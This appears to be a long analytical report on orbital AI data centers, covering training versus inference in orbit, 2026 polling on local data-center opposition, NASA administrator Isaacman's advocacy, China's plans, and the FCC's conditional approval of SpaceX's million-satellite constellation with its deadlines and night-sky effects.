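Van Berkel concludes that training in orbit would cost more than 100 times as much as on the ground, and calls this a rough indication. The figure depends heavily on the assumed laser speed and batch size. With the 10-terabit links that Google proposes, the transfer would take 12 milliseconds, only four times as long as the computation. Sixteen such beams side by side would cut it to less than a millisecond. Larger batches also help because they require fewer exchanges. Meta used up to 16 million tokens per batch for its largest Llama 3 model, and batches of that size alone would reduce the delay from 400 times the computation time to about 25 times.

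Van Berkel accepts that faster lasers could change the result, but doubts they would let orbit match the ground. Operators would have to aim tens of thousands of beams, and a message would still take about 600 microseconds to cross the cube, compared with 4 on the ground. Putting more chips on each satellite doesn't help, because fewer satellites means fewer links between the two halves. Van Berkel thinks it isn't credible that the largest models could be trained competitively in orbit within two to three years, and that even ten years is optimistic. That forecast is more convincing than the factor of 100, because Google's links had worked only on a laboratory bench when the paper came out.

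### The case for training and the case for inference

The property firm JLL argues in *Data centers in space* that training AI models suits orbit better than answering users' requests. According to JLL, training, batch processing and simulation can tolerate delays and interrupted connections. They also use the most energy, so they gain the most from moving to where power is plentiful. JLL thinks real-time work should stay on the ground near its users.

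Gaalema and colleagues argue instead that inference suits orbit better than training, because training needs the chips to stay closely synchronized, while many inference requests can wait and need no contact with other satellites. Elbert and colleagues would also keep the training of large models on Earth.

JLL is right that training needs little contact with the ground. The 10 trillion tokens in the earlier example are about 40 terabytes of text, which Turyshev's average link could carry in under four hours, though video would take much longer. But JLL's argument leaves out the links among the chips, which make training so difficult in van Berkel's comparison. Training could still work on a small scale. At van Berkel's speeds, one satellite with a single rack could train the example's 100-billion-parameter model in about nine months.

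Inference avoids the problem if the whole model fits on one satellite. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 1 terabyte at one byte per parameter. A rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips, to which Musk compared AI1, has about 20 terabytes of memory. Van Berkel calls the prospects for this kind of inference promising. Errors caused by radiation also do less harm in inference than in training.

Inference also needs less ground-link capacity than JLL suggests. Gaalema and colleagues calculate that 512 of their 1-kilowatt panels could serve 256 users at once, generating 553 tokens a second for each. That is about a million tokens, or roughly 4 megabytes of text, per kilowatt-hour. Turyshev's link could carry 14.8 gigabytes for each kilowatt-hour used by a 1-megawatt satellite, thousands of times more. Generating video or searching large files stored on the ground would come much closer to the link's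 limit.

Delay isn't a serious obstacle for chatbots, although Elbert and colleagues would keep interactive assistants on the ground because of it. A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit may be a quarter of the way around the world from a user at midday. Light covers that distance in less than 40 milliseconds, and a chatbot often takes seconds to finish an answer. Relays would add to the delay, which could matter for controlling a vehicle or trading shares.

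Processing data collected in space, such as radar images, has the clearest case for orbit, and Turyshev ranks it first. Computers on communications satellites come second, since they can share the power, steering and ground links those satellites already need. General computing for people on Earth comes last. Being in orbit adds nothing to its value, so it has to compete on cost.

Elbert and colleagues nevertheless expect orbital data centers to take 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI data center market by 2040. Some of that would be government work that must not pass through foreign networks, but the largest potential market is inference that isn't urgent, such as translating documents in bulk or reviewing contracts. They expect customers to pay more for this in orbit than on Earth. It's hard to see why, since customers who can wait can also send the work to wherever on Earth computing is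 cheapest.

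## August 2026: local opposition, the race with China and NASA's part

Computing in orbit could find buyers even at two or three times the price if companies couldn't get permission to build enough data centers on Earth. By August 2026, permission was becoming harder to get because most Americans didn't want a data center near them. Fox News presented Isaacman's remark as an answer to that opposition, alongside its own polling.

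### The Fox News polls

In a mid-June Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, 67 percent opposed having data centers in their area and 32 percent were in favor, with a margin of error of 3 points. A second Fox News poll, published on 27 July, found 70 percent against building AI data centers in their area. Balara (2026), in *Fox News Poll*, put opponents 40 points ahead of supporters.

Fox News usually interviews about 1,200 registered voters, chosen at random from a national list, for its national polls, according to its methodology statement (Fox News, 2026). With samples of that size, a rise from 67 to 70 percent could easily be due to chance.

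Voters in the July poll also chose between slowing construction to address environmental and community concerns and building as quickly as possible to keep a competitive edge over China. Seventy-nine percent chose to slow down. An earlier poll for The Center Square, a news service, offered a similar choice. Fifty-four percent thought new data centers weren't worth the strain on local power, water and infrastructure, while 29 percent thought they were important for national security and competing with China, according to Power 107's *Poll*. That survey used volunteers from an online panel, so it is weaker evidence than a random sample.

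Both questions present local comfort and the race with China as a trade-off. Isaacman's proposal is politically attractive because it seems to avoid that trade-off. Neither question, as reported, included data centers in orbit as an option, so the results don't show whether voters would want them.

Other pollsters also found majorities against local data centers. Opposition was 71 percent in a March telephone poll by Gallup (2026) and 57 percent in Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*, from late November. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) reports another survey, and TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026) covers one by Embold Research.

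| Pollster | Date in 2026 | People asked | Opposed to one nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 2–18 March | 1,000 adults | 71% |
| Fox News | 12–15 June | 1,002 registered voters | 67% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 adult citizens | 61% |
| Fox News | published 27 July | registered voters | 70% |
| Embold Research | mid-August | 2,045 registered voters | 75% |
| Rasmussen Reports | published 23 November | voters | 57% |

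Unlike all of these polls, a survey by the consultancy Milltown Partners found that more people would support a data center near their home (38 percent) than oppose it (34 percent), according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). The other 28 percent didn't take a side, compared with about 1 percent in Fox News' June poll. Many people without a firm view probably say no when they have to choose, which would explain much of the difference in results.

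Comparing results from the same pollster over time is safer. Annenberg's figure rose from 49 to 61 percent in four months. In Embold's polls for Heatmap Pro, strong support for a local data center fell from 13 to 4 percent in a year.

### Bans, bills and the November elections

The New Orleans city council had already passed a one-year ban on data centers, according to Axios' *New Orleans hits pause on data centers amid AI backlash* (2026). In October a state senator in Virginia, one of the world's biggest data center markets, proposed a three-year statewide moratorium, the trade publication DatacenterDynamics reported. Milltown found 49 percent of people in favor of a temporary halt to new construction and 16 percent against. Evidently, many people who could accept a data center nearby still want construction to slow down.

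Public opposition has stalled or blocked more than $100 billion of projects, according to the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026).

The dispute is partly about money. Georgia estimates that it loses $2.5 billion in one year to tax breaks for data centers, Virginia $1.6 billion and Texas $1 billion, according to figures from the watchdog group Good Jobs First in NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home, new* (2026).

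Gallup had warned that politicians who favored local data centers were taking a risk. The Trump administration nevertheless told federal agencies to speed up permits, citing China as a rival. On his social network, Trump accused communities that blocked data centers of choosing poverty. Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio who faced an election in November, proposed a bill on data centers' power and water costs. Shortly before the vote, Volcovici and Lange reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 people in which 64 percent disagreed that building data centers rapidly was mainly a good thing.

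Rasmussen Reports credits opposition to data centers with a "huge impact" on the midterms, but Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Transformer's view is more plausible because voters had many other reasons to choose a party. Still, the issue mattered enough for candidates to want an answer to it, and Isaacman offered one ten weeks before the vote.

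### How Isaacman's case for orbit changed

Isaacman was interested in orbital data centers before local opposition became a national issue. About a week after the Senate confirmed him in December 2025, he laid out plans that included them, along with nuclear power and mining helium-3 on the Moon, according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that republishes news. Helium-3 is a rare gas that might one day fuel fusion reactors. In these plans, data centers were one more industry that could give people a reason to work in space.

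By July Isaacman was backing SpaceX's plan and talking about a space race with China. On the New York Post podcast in early August, he presented moving data centers to orbit as an answer to public anger about them. His remark on 26 August combined the two arguments.

The politics of building data centers on Earth had changed, but the engineering had not changed enough to explain the new emphasis. Starship did not reach orbit until the end of September, and SpaceX's factory in Texas had not yet made a satellite. The podcast came within about two weeks of Fox News' second poll, though the timing alone doesn't prove that polling influenced Isaacman.

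### How much opposition orbit could relieve

In the July poll, half of the opponents, or about 35 percent of all voters, named environmental issues as their chief concern, including energy and water use, pollution and noise. A data center in orbit would use no local water or grid power and make no noise for neighbors, so Isaacman's proposal is relevant to these concerns, though rockets and satellites burning up in the atmosphere would still cause pollution.

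Moving data centers to orbit would give people who object to AI itself less reason to change their minds. In Milltown's poll, only 8 percent of those who opposed data centers knew of one near their home. The rest may see a data center as a symbol of everything they dislike about AI, even if it is in orbit.

Two other findings suggest that the recent anger is mostly about the data centers themselves. Annenberg found a 12-point rise in local opposition, but the share of people who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68 percent. In Fox News' June poll, 10 percent of voters described AI as dangerous or said they were afraid of it, down from 16 percent in 2023. Both numbers should have risen if people opposed data centers mainly because they feared AI.

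Timing is a much bigger obstacle. SpaceX plans its first computing satellites for late 2027 or 2028. If it then made them as fast as it makes Starlink satellites now, about 3,600 a year, they would add roughly 440 megawatts a year at 120 kilowatts each. Two years of production would supply about 0.9 gigawatts, which is slightly less than SpaceX's two Colossus sites already provide on the ground and under 2 percent of the 57 gigawatts of growth forecast for the world's data centers.

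If SpaceX met Musk's target of 100 gigawatts a year, seven months of launches would cover the whole increase. But it would have to make satellites about 230 times as fast as it does today.

Replacing only the stalled projects would take fewer satellites. At Epoch AI's figure of $44 billion per gigawatt, the $100 billion in stalled projects would buy about 2.3 gigawatts. Replacing that would take about 19,000 satellites, or more than five years of production at the Starlink rate. If the $100 billion covers only buildings and power equipment, not chips, the lost capacity is about 7 gigawatts, and replacing it would take three times as many satellites.

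Regulators could deal with some of the complaints without waiting for data centers to move to orbit. The Union of Concerned Scientists wants them to charge data center owners the cost of connecting to the grid, so that other customers don't pay it, according to NationofChange. States could also end the tax breaks. Neither step would help people who live beside a noisy cooling plant.

### What China has launched and plans

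China already has a small group of computing satellites in orbit. On 14 May 2025 a Long March 2D rocket launched the first 12 satellites of the Three-Body Computing Constellation, a project of the government-backed Zhejiang Lab and the company ADA Space. The developers say each satellite can perform up to 744 trillion operations a second and the group can perform 5 quadrillion. Twelve times 744 trillion is nearly 9 quadrillion, so the satellites may not all be equally fast. An H100 can perform about 2 quadrillion of the simple 8-bit operations that such figures normally refer to, so the whole group has the computing power of between two and five H100s, compared with the one H100 on Starcloud-1.

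The developers plan to expand the constellation to 2,800 satellites with a combined speed of 1,000 quadrillion operations a second. About 500 H100 chips could match that speed, and two or three of SpaceX's AI1 satellites could power that many chips. The Chinese satellites would largely process data collected in space and would add very little to China's capacity to train or run large AI models.

Two other Chinese plans are closer to Isaacman's proposal. In November 2025, officials in Beijing presented a design for a data center of more than 1 gigawatt in a dawn-dusk orbit 700 to 800 kilometers up. They plan to build it in stages until 2035. In January 2026, the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation, the state-owned company that builds most of the country's rockets, promised gigawatt-scale computing in space within five years.

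China would struggle to launch a gigawatt of orbital data centers. Even if its satellites were as light as SpaceX says AI1 is, they would weigh about 14,000 tons, nearly twice as much as SpaceX had put into orbit in total by March 2026. China and all of SpaceX's other competitors together launch less than a fifth of the mass that reaches orbit each year. The plans show that China takes orbital computing seriously, but not that it is ahead.

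### Would orbital computing decide the AI race?

The case for Isaacman's claim is that the United States can use its advantage in rockets to make up for its weakness in electricity. China has been adding electricity about twice as fast as the United States, but the United States has by far the most capacity to launch satellites. If power is what limits AI, the United States can get more of it by launching solar panels.

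Local opposition strengthens this argument. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, compares data centers to the highways that made cars useful. Castro argues that a country can't lead in AI while opposing the infrastructure it needs, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds* (2026). Castro wants Americans to accept more data centers, but anyone who agrees that opposition threatens US leadership in AI and expects voters to remain opposed has a reason to consider putting data centers in orbit.

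The argument fails if chips are scarcer than power. In that case, each chip a company launches is one it could have used on Earth, where computing is cheaper. Launching a chip adds to the country's computing power only if the chip would otherwise have sat unused for lack of electricity. SpaceX itself warns investors about chip shortages.

How much orbital data centers could help the US win the race with China also depends on what winning means. Peter Beling gives two definitions. One requires the best models, and training those is the work satellites do worst. The other requires the whole world to rely on open American models. Serving billions of people takes a huge amount of inference, which suits satellites much better. But customers can run open models on any computer in any country, so the chips don't have to be American or in orbit.

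Satellites would also be vulnerable in a conflict. According to the University of Virginia School of Data Science, Beling counts attacks on them among the risks of moving AI to space and thinks trustworthy, resilient systems matter more than raw speed. A government might still pay extra to process its own satellite data in orbit, and DatacenterDynamics suggests that, despite the marketing, strategic priorities may be securing demand for such computers. That demand could support a useful industry without determining who has the best AI.

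Orbital computing is very unlikely to decide the race with China before 2030. It could matter in the 2030s, but only if SpaceX gets close to Musk's launch rates, power on the ground stays scarce and chips become plentiful.

Orbital data centers are more directly linked to the space race, where they could both help and hinder NASA. The United States and China are both trying to land astronauts on the Moon, and NASA has hired SpaceX to build a lander based on Starship. Frequent data center launches would give SpaceX practice flying Starship and a reason to build more. But they would also compete with NASA for flights, because each trip to the Moon needs several extra Starships to refuel the lander in orbit.

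### What NASA can do

The FCC approved SpaceX's constellation in November, and the Federal Aviation Administration licenses launches and re-entries. NASA doesn't license commercial satellites, and Isaacman has no vote in either agency's decisions.

NASA has more influence as a customer. It awarded SpaceX $2.9 billion in 2021 and another $1.15 billion in 2022 to develop the lunar lander, and that money also helps SpaceX develop the rocket its data centers depend on. NASA could also rent computing in orbit if a company offered it. In written answers to the Senate Commerce Committee, Isaacman said that commercial constellations can supply some Earth observations more cheaply than NASA can, while others need NASA's own satellites. By the same reasoning, NASA would rent computing in orbit long before it built its own orbital computer.

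The agency also pays for technology that such computers need. It has hosted commercial servers from Hewlett Packard Enterprise on the International Space Station since 2017, and in 2022 it hired the chipmaker Microchip to develop a processor with at least 100 times the computing capacity of the spacecraft processors then in use. In 2023 a laser on a small NASA satellite sent data to the ground at 200 gigabits a second. These projects serve NASA's own missions. Companies that want to fly thousands of ordinary AI chips can learn from them but would still have to solve the weight and heat problems themselves.

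NASA can also tell the FCC when it thinks a constellation is dangerous. In February 2022 it warned that SpaceX's plan for 30,000 second-generation Starlink satellites would more than double the number of tracked objects in orbit. That December the FCC approved 7,500 of them and put off a decision on the rest. NASA's advice can therefore influence the FCC, but it isn't binding. The agency would find it harder to speak freely about the dangers of a million data center satellites when its administrator has called for data centers in orbit.

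Isaacman attached no program or budget line to his proposal, and President Trump has not ordered one. Trump's space policy order of 18 December 2025, *Ensuring American Space Superiority*, calls for Americans to return to the Moon by 2028, the first parts of a permanent outpost there by 2030, and nuclear reactors on the Moon and in orbit. Orbital data centers are not among its goals. The closest goal is to attract at least $50 billion of additional investment to American space businesses by 2028, some of which could go to companies that build orbital data centers.

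NASA couldn't pay for many data centers in any case. The administration proposed cutting its funding by 24 percent for 2026, according to GovCIO Media's *NASA Chief Pushes Agency to the ‘Near Impossible’*. Congress rejected most of the cut and gave the agency about $24.4 billion. At the prices Epoch AI gives, that whole budget would build just over half a gigawatt of data centers on the ground, and less in orbit.

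### Isaacman's ties to SpaceX

Isaacman's history with SpaceX gives people reason to ask whose interests his proposal serves. *Billionaire NASA chief who’s been to space twice says critics of billionaire* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he helped pay for Inspiration4, the 2021 flight he led on a SpaceX Dragon capsule. He took part in the first commercial spacewalk on his second SpaceX mission, in 2024. Shift4, the payments company he founded, invested $27.5 million in SpaceX in 2021.

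When senators considered Isaacman's nomination, they asked about his payments to SpaceX and his investments in it. He replied that he had flown with SpaceX because no one else had been able to take astronauts to orbit and back since the space shuttle retired. He argued that, in that respect, his relationship with the company was no different from NASA's. This is a fair explanation of why he chose SpaceX, but it doesn't address the senators' main worry that someone with a long business relationship with a contractor would now oversee its contracts.

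Sludge's *Musk-Recruited NASA Head Pushes Nuclear Agenda Tied to SpaceX* (2026) finds a similar pattern in Isaacman's support for nuclear power in space. The heads of three nuclear start-ups with links to SpaceX took part in a panel on nuclear regulation at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. Isaacman has said that Trump's 2025 orders loosening nuclear rules would help cut through bureaucracy. These connections show that people around SpaceX stand to gain from policies he supports, but they aren't evidence that he supports them for that reason. He had argued for a larger space economy from the start.

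Isaacman's support for orbital data centers could also help Google, Blue Origin and Starcloud. But SpaceX sells launches to its competitors, so it can profit even if one of them builds the data center.

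## September to December 2026: Google's test flight and the FCC's approval

NASA did not start an orbital data center program after Isaacman's interview, but Google put AI chips into orbit within about five weeks. Three months after the interview, the FCC approved the constellation that SpaceX had applied for in January.

### Google's chips reach orbit

Google's AI chips reached orbit around 1 October 2026, eleven months after the company published its Project Suncatcher design. The flight can reveal faults that Google's proton-beam test missed, because heavier particles also hit chips in orbit. These particles are rarer than protons but can do more damage.

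Checking the error rate takes longer. At the rate the beam test implies, a chip running nonstop in Suncatcher's planned orbit since 1 October would have made one or two silent errors on average by early December, with about a one-in-five chance of none. Google would need many chips or many months to tell whether a low error count was just luck, and wear would take years to show.

Google plans to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027 with Planet, a company that photographs the Earth from orbit. Google wants to use them to test its chips further and to try laser links between satellites. The links are less proven than the chips, since Google had tried them only on a laboratory bench. With two satellites, Google can test whether a laser beam stays on a moving neighbor, but not whether the full cluster of 81 can hold formation or train one model together.

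### The next computers for orbit

On 1 December Nvidia showed a computing platform for space that it had designed with SpaceX. Any computer for SpaceX's AI1 satellite has to tolerate coolant hotter than 60°C, the Austin team's limit for top Nvidia chips with ordinary liquid cooling, because the satellite's 110-square-meter radiator is too small to stay that cool. Staying at 60°C would take about 119 square meters under ideal conditions and 195 with Turyshev's losses. At Turyshev's 5 kilograms per square meter, a 195-square-meter radiator would weigh over 400 kilograms more than the 110-square-meter one, on a satellite that should weigh about 2 tons.

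Starcloud's next satellite is due to launch on a Falcon 9 in January 2027, according to *Starcloud has ordered Starlink lasers for a network of orbital data*, and will be the company's first to run commercial cloud computing jobs. It weighs 450 kilograms and should generate about 8 kilowatts, which is about 56 kilograms per kilowatt. That is within Turyshev's range of 34 to 59. The figure would be slightly higher counting only the power that reaches the chips.

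The satellite after that, Starcloud-3, would weigh 3 tons and generate 200 kilowatts. That is 15 kilograms per kilowatt, close to SpaceX's figure for AI1. Starcloud would have to cut the weight per kilowatt by nearly three-quarters from one satellite to the next, though larger satellites do save weight because they need only one set of radios and steering equipment. Starcloud-3 also needs Starship, which Starcloud's chief executive, Philip Johnston, thinks may be ready for customers' payloads in mid to late 2028.

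### What the FCC approved

The FCC approved SpaceX's constellation, Starmind, on 25 November 2026, eight months after the arguments closed. Its February notice had set deadlines of 6 March for opponents' petitions and 23 March for final replies. Jewett (2026), in *FCC Approves SpaceX’s 1-Million Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*, calls the approval sweeping. EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital* (2026) stresses that the agency granted only part of the application and deferred the rest. SpaceX got the number of satellites it wanted but not all the exemptions, so both descriptions are fair.

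FCC Chairman Brendan Carr presented the decision in much the same terms as Isaacman's remark. "America is leading the world into the era of super intelligence," Carr said, according to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats* (2026).

FCC staff issued the order, DA 26-1273, under delegated authority (the "DA" in its number), without a vote of the commissioners. Opponents normally have 30 days to ask the commissioners to review such an order, and can go to court after that.

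The FCC is letting SpaceX use six combinations of orbital height and tilt to the equator, according to *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026). The heights range from 500 to 1,002 kilometers, according to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*. SpaceX had asked for heights up to 2,000 kilometers, but the new ceiling barely restricts it, because the highest orbit in the sample layout it sent the FCC in March was also 1,002 kilometers. The lowest orbit in that layout was 686 kilometers, so at least one of the six permitted orbits must be lower, which could allow AI1's reported height of 600 kilometers.

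The ceiling rules out permanent sunlight, because a dawn-dusk orbit stays out of the Earth's shadow all year only above roughly 1,400 kilometers. For several weeks a year, a satellite at 1,000 kilometers passes through the shadow on each orbit.

### The conditions on radio

The order allows SpaceX to use two blocks of frequencies in the Ka band, a part of the radio spectrum that many internet satellites use. SpaceX may use 18.8 to 19.3 gigahertz for signals to the ground and 28.6 to 29.1 gigahertz for signals to the satellites. CircleID reports that SpaceX may use these frequencies only as a backup and in emergencies, to track the satellites, check their condition and send them commands. Newsweek reports that radio may also supplement the laser links between satellites. CircleID's version fits better with SpaceX's application, which proposed radio only as a backup.

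SpaceX has to coordinate its transmissions with other current and future satellite operators in these frequencies. It can't demand protection from their signals. If its transmissions cause documented harmful interference, it must stop them immediately and fix the problem before resuming.

These terms explain why the FCC could approve so many satellites at once. An FCC order of January 2026 had raised SpaceX's limit for second-generation Starlink satellites from 7,500 to 15,000 and put off a decision on any more. Ten months later, the agency authorized up to a million satellites for the same company. Starlink satellites constantly transmit to customers by radio, so each additional one can add interference, whereas a Starmind satellite needs almost no radio when its lasers work.

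The emergency rule may not work well if many satellites need it at once, though. A software fault or a solar storm could disable the lasers on thousands of satellites, and they would all need the same narrow set of frequencies. If that caused harmful interference, SpaceX would have to stop the transmissions responsible, even if it had no other way to steer those satellites.

### How the FCC answered the objections

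Amazon and Viasat, which operate competing satellites, objected. CircleID lists interference, crowded orbits, debris and environmental damage among opponents' concerns. The radio conditions are a strong answer to the concern about interference, because they make SpaceX solely responsible for avoiding it.

An unbuilt constellation can harm competitors if it holds frequencies they could use. Amazon could therefore call SpaceX's plan both unlikely to happen and a threat to competition without contradicting itself, though SpaceX had mocked it for doing so. SpaceX had asked the FCC to exempt it from deadlines, but the FCC gave it a longer schedule instead. The deadlines and the duty to coordinate with future operators protect newcomers' access to frequencies more than their access to the best orbits.

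The FCC ruled that any effects on the environment and astronomy were outside its jurisdiction, so it left the astronomers' objections undecided. It had signaled this approach on 30 September, when it exempted space activities from certain federal environmental rules, according to Jewett (2026) in *FCC Continues Deregulation Push with Environmental Regulations and More Spectrum*.

The FCC also postponed part of its decision on disposal, namely whether to grant SpaceX's request to get rid of some old satellites by means other than burning them up in the atmosphere.

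### Four deadlines

*FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (Neenan, 2026) reports that SpaceX needs only one satellite in orbit by 25 November 2033. The later deadlines are much harder to meet. The table shows the pace they require if SpaceX does only the minimum at each stage, and the power the satellites would supply at AI1's average of 120 kilowatts.

| Deadline | Satellites | New satellites a day since the previous deadline | Computing power |
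|---|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2033 | 1 | – | 120 kW |
| 25 November 2035 | 100,000 | about 137 | 12 GW |
| 25 November 2038 | 500,000 | about 365 | 60 GW |
| 25 November 2040 | 1,000,000 | about 685 | 120 GW |

SpaceX has twelve years to launch half the constellation and fourteen to finish it, compared with the usual six and nine. If it took all twelve years to launch the first half, it would have to launch the other half in two. That would require 685 satellites a day, three times the rate needed to launch half a million under the usual six-year deadline.

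The pace is far beyond SpaceX's current rate. The company had about 9,422 Starlink satellites in orbit in January, according to IET's *SpaceX granted approval to launch another 7,500 next-gen Starlink satellites* (2026), and more than 11,000 in November, according to Newsweek. That is a net gain of about five a day. Its factory makes about ten a day. At 685 a day, SpaceX would launch as many satellites every 16 days as it now has in orbit.

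A Starship carrying 100 tons could hold about 47 AI1 satellites, which weigh 2.1 tons each. Launching 365 satellites a day would take nearly 8 flights a day, and launching 685 would take more than 14, or about 5,300 a year. SpaceX made 165 orbital launches in 2025. If each Starship carried only 26 satellites, as on its two most recent flights, launching 685 a day would take about 26 flights a day.

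Meeting Musk's forecast of 100 gigawatts a year by early 2030 would take about 2,300 AI1 satellites a day, more than three times the fastest pace in the FCC's schedule. SpaceX could reach that rate ten years late and still meet every deadline in its license.

### Replacing satellites that wear out

If SpaceX began in January 2028 and launched at a constant rate until the final deadline in November 2040, it would need only about 210 satellites a day. But satellites typically last about five years, so those launched before November 2035 would probably be gone by the deadline.

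If the FCC counts only working satellites, SpaceX would have to launch all one million in the last five years, an average of about 550 a day. Starting early wouldn't reduce that rate. If SpaceX followed the minimum schedule, it would also have to replace its first 100,000 satellites between 2038 and 2040, raising the pace in those years from 685 to about 820 a day. Keeping a million satellites running after that would take about 550 replacements a day.

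To have 100,000 working satellites by the 2035 deadline, SpaceX would need to launch about 20,000 a year from late 2030, five or six times as many as its Starlink factory makes now. With 47 satellites on each Starship, that would take about 420 flights a year, about two and a half times SpaceX's launches in 2025. This is very ambitious, but much closer to what SpaceX has already done than 14 Starship flights a day. If the company instead made Starmind satellites at its current Starlink rate from the start of 2028, it would have built about 29,000 by the deadline, and more than a third would be over five years old.

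### If SpaceX misses a deadline

The FCC authorized SpaceX to deploy up to one million satellites, though headlines such as KSBY's *US authorizes SpaceX to deploy 1 million satellites for AI data centers* (2026) omit the "up to". Newsweek notes that the authorization does not specify whether SpaceX must launch them all. Under the FCC's ordinary rules, an operator that misses a deadline keeps the satellites it already has in orbit and loses permission to add the rest.

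The FCC can also be flexible about deadlines. It licensed Amazon's internet constellation in 2020 and required 1,616 satellites, half of the total, by 30 July 2026. Amazon asked for relief from that deadline on the same day that SpaceX filed its application for Starmind, according to a 2026 FCC order on Amazon's constellation. SpaceX opposed an extension. In June the FCC waived the deadline but took away the constellation's spectrum priority until March 2028, according to *FCC gives Amazon Leo more time on satellite deployment but strips its* (Stan, 2026).

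Losing priority hurts Amazon because its business depends on sending data to customers by radio. The same penalty would hardly affect Starmind, which uses radio only as a backup and has no interference protection to lose. So the FCC would have to either cut the number of satellites SpaceX may launch or accept the delay.

SpaceX's license runs for 15 years from the date the company certifies that its first satellite works. If that happens in late 2027, the license will expire in late 2042, two years after the final deadline, unless the FCC renews it. A first satellite in November 2033 would move the expiry to 2048.

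### What a license proves

The approval lets SpaceX legally use the radio links it needs as a backup, and investors no longer have to worry that the FCC might refuse. SpaceX can now design its factory and satellites for known orbits and frequencies. It still needs launch licenses from the Federal Aviation Administration.

However, a license to use frequencies is weak evidence that the constellation will work. The FCC's deadlines don't require SpaceX to sell any computing, train a model or compete with data centers on the ground. If a radiator were too small or a satellite cost too much, that would be a problem for SpaceX but not for the FCC, as long as the satellites reached the right orbits on time and didn't interfere with anyone. Amazon had a license for six years and still needed more time to launch half of its constellation, even though internet satellites were a proven technology.

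The order's reporting rules could be more informative than the approval itself. SpaceX must report every 1 January and 1 July how many satellites it has deployed and how many it has taken out of operation. Once a few thousand are flying, outsiders will get a first idea from those numbers of how long computing satellites last, which Turyshev could only assume. The reports may not show whether a satellite failed or SpaceX retired it to make room for a newer one.

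### Where the rivals stand

The Secure World Foundation, which studies the safe use of space, lists nine companies planning orbital data centers. Smith reports that five are American and need FCC approval for radio links to the ground. Only SpaceX has it so far. Carr mentioned "competitor constellations" when announcing the decision, which suggests that the agency is open to approving others.

Blue Origin's 51,600 satellites, Cowboy Space's 20,000 and the 88,000 that Starcloud is working toward add up to about 160,000, less than a sixth of SpaceX's limit. Of these three rivals, Starcloud depends the most on SpaceX, because it plans to launch its next two satellites on SpaceX rockets and has ordered Starlink lasers to connect its network.

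The FCC has no authority over China's plans. Officials in Beijing have planned a gigawatt data center that would fly at 700 to 800 kilometers, the same region where SpaceX's sample layout puts about 245,000 sun-synchronous satellites. If both projects go ahead at those heights, the two countries will have to agree on how to share the region, because an American license gives SpaceX no right to keep Chinese satellites out.

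## Collisions, re-entry and the night sky

Isaacman's proposal is appealing partly because no one would live near the data centers, but satellites are visible from the ground, other spacecraft have to avoid them, and old ones burn up in the atmosphere. CBS News' *Would filling space with orbital data centers ruin the night sky?* (2026) quotes one expert as saying that data centers in space "would be visible from everybody's backyard". Astronomers and other experts told CBS that Americans might see more of them than of the thousands on the ground.

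### Why dawn-dusk satellites shine after sunset

Satellites shine by reflecting sunlight. Most satellites in low orbit go dark during the evening, when they enter the Earth's shadow. A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit rarely enters the shadow, so it usually stays visible from the ground until it sets.

Marcy (2026), in *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth*, worked out how long that takes. At sunset, a ring of dawn-dusk satellites passes roughly overhead from north to south. The Earth then carries the observer eastward at 15 degrees an hour, and the ring sinks toward the western horizon. It sets when the observer has turned through an angle α, given by

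cos α = R ÷ (R + h),

where R is the Earth's radius (6,371 kilometers) and h is the satellites' height. At 500 kilometers the angle is 22 degrees, which takes about 90 minutes. At 1,000 kilometers, near the top of the range the FCC approved, it is 30 degrees, or two hours. The ring is visible for equally long before sunrise.

Those times apply at the equator. Toward the poles, the satellites would be visible for most of the night in winter and around the equinoxes, according to Scientific American's *Orbital data centers could transform our night sky forever*.

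### Marcy's four-kilometer arrays

Marcy's March 2026 paper describes far larger objects than SpaceX has asked to launch. It assumes 5-gigawatt data centers like Starcloud's abandoned station, each with about 15 square kilometers of solar panels in a square nearly 4 kilometers on a side.

Marcy estimates the brightness by scaling up from Starlink satellites, which have about 105 square meters of panels and a magnitude of 6 to 7.5. On astronomers' magnitude scale, lower numbers are brighter, and a difference of five means a factor of 100 in brightness. The faintest stars most people can see from a dark place are around magnitude 6. An array with 140,000 times the area would reflect about 140,000 times as much light, making it 13 magnitudes brighter. Its magnitude would be between –5.5 and –7, several times brighter than Venus and bright enough to see by day.

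Marcy expects "dozens" of these arrays to form a chain across the sky but doesn't say how many would be in orbit. An observer under a ring 500 kilometers up can see about an eighth of it. The ring would need about 200 arrays, with a combined power of 1 terawatt, for two dozen to be in view at once. Launching them would take ten years at the rate Musk hopes to reach.

Some of the paper's other claims don't hold up. Marcy writes in the abstract that the arrays would block stars for minutes at a time, but gives the duration as seconds in the text. A 4-kilometer panel moving at 7.6 kilometers a second would cover a star overhead for about half a second. Marcy also compares the arrays' apparent size to the Moon's, but a panel that faces the Sun is edge-on to a person directly below it. Marcy writes that stars and galaxies would vanish and reappear during twilight surveys, but doesn't estimate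 how much data astronomers would lose.

### The same calculation for AI1

AI1 would have about 600 square meters of panels. Marcy's scaling gives it a magnitude of about 4 to 5.6 at Starlink's height. In the highest orbits SpaceX plans, the extra distance would make it up to 1.3 magnitudes fainter. Many of the satellites would look like faint stars from a dark place, but a person in a city would probably not see them.

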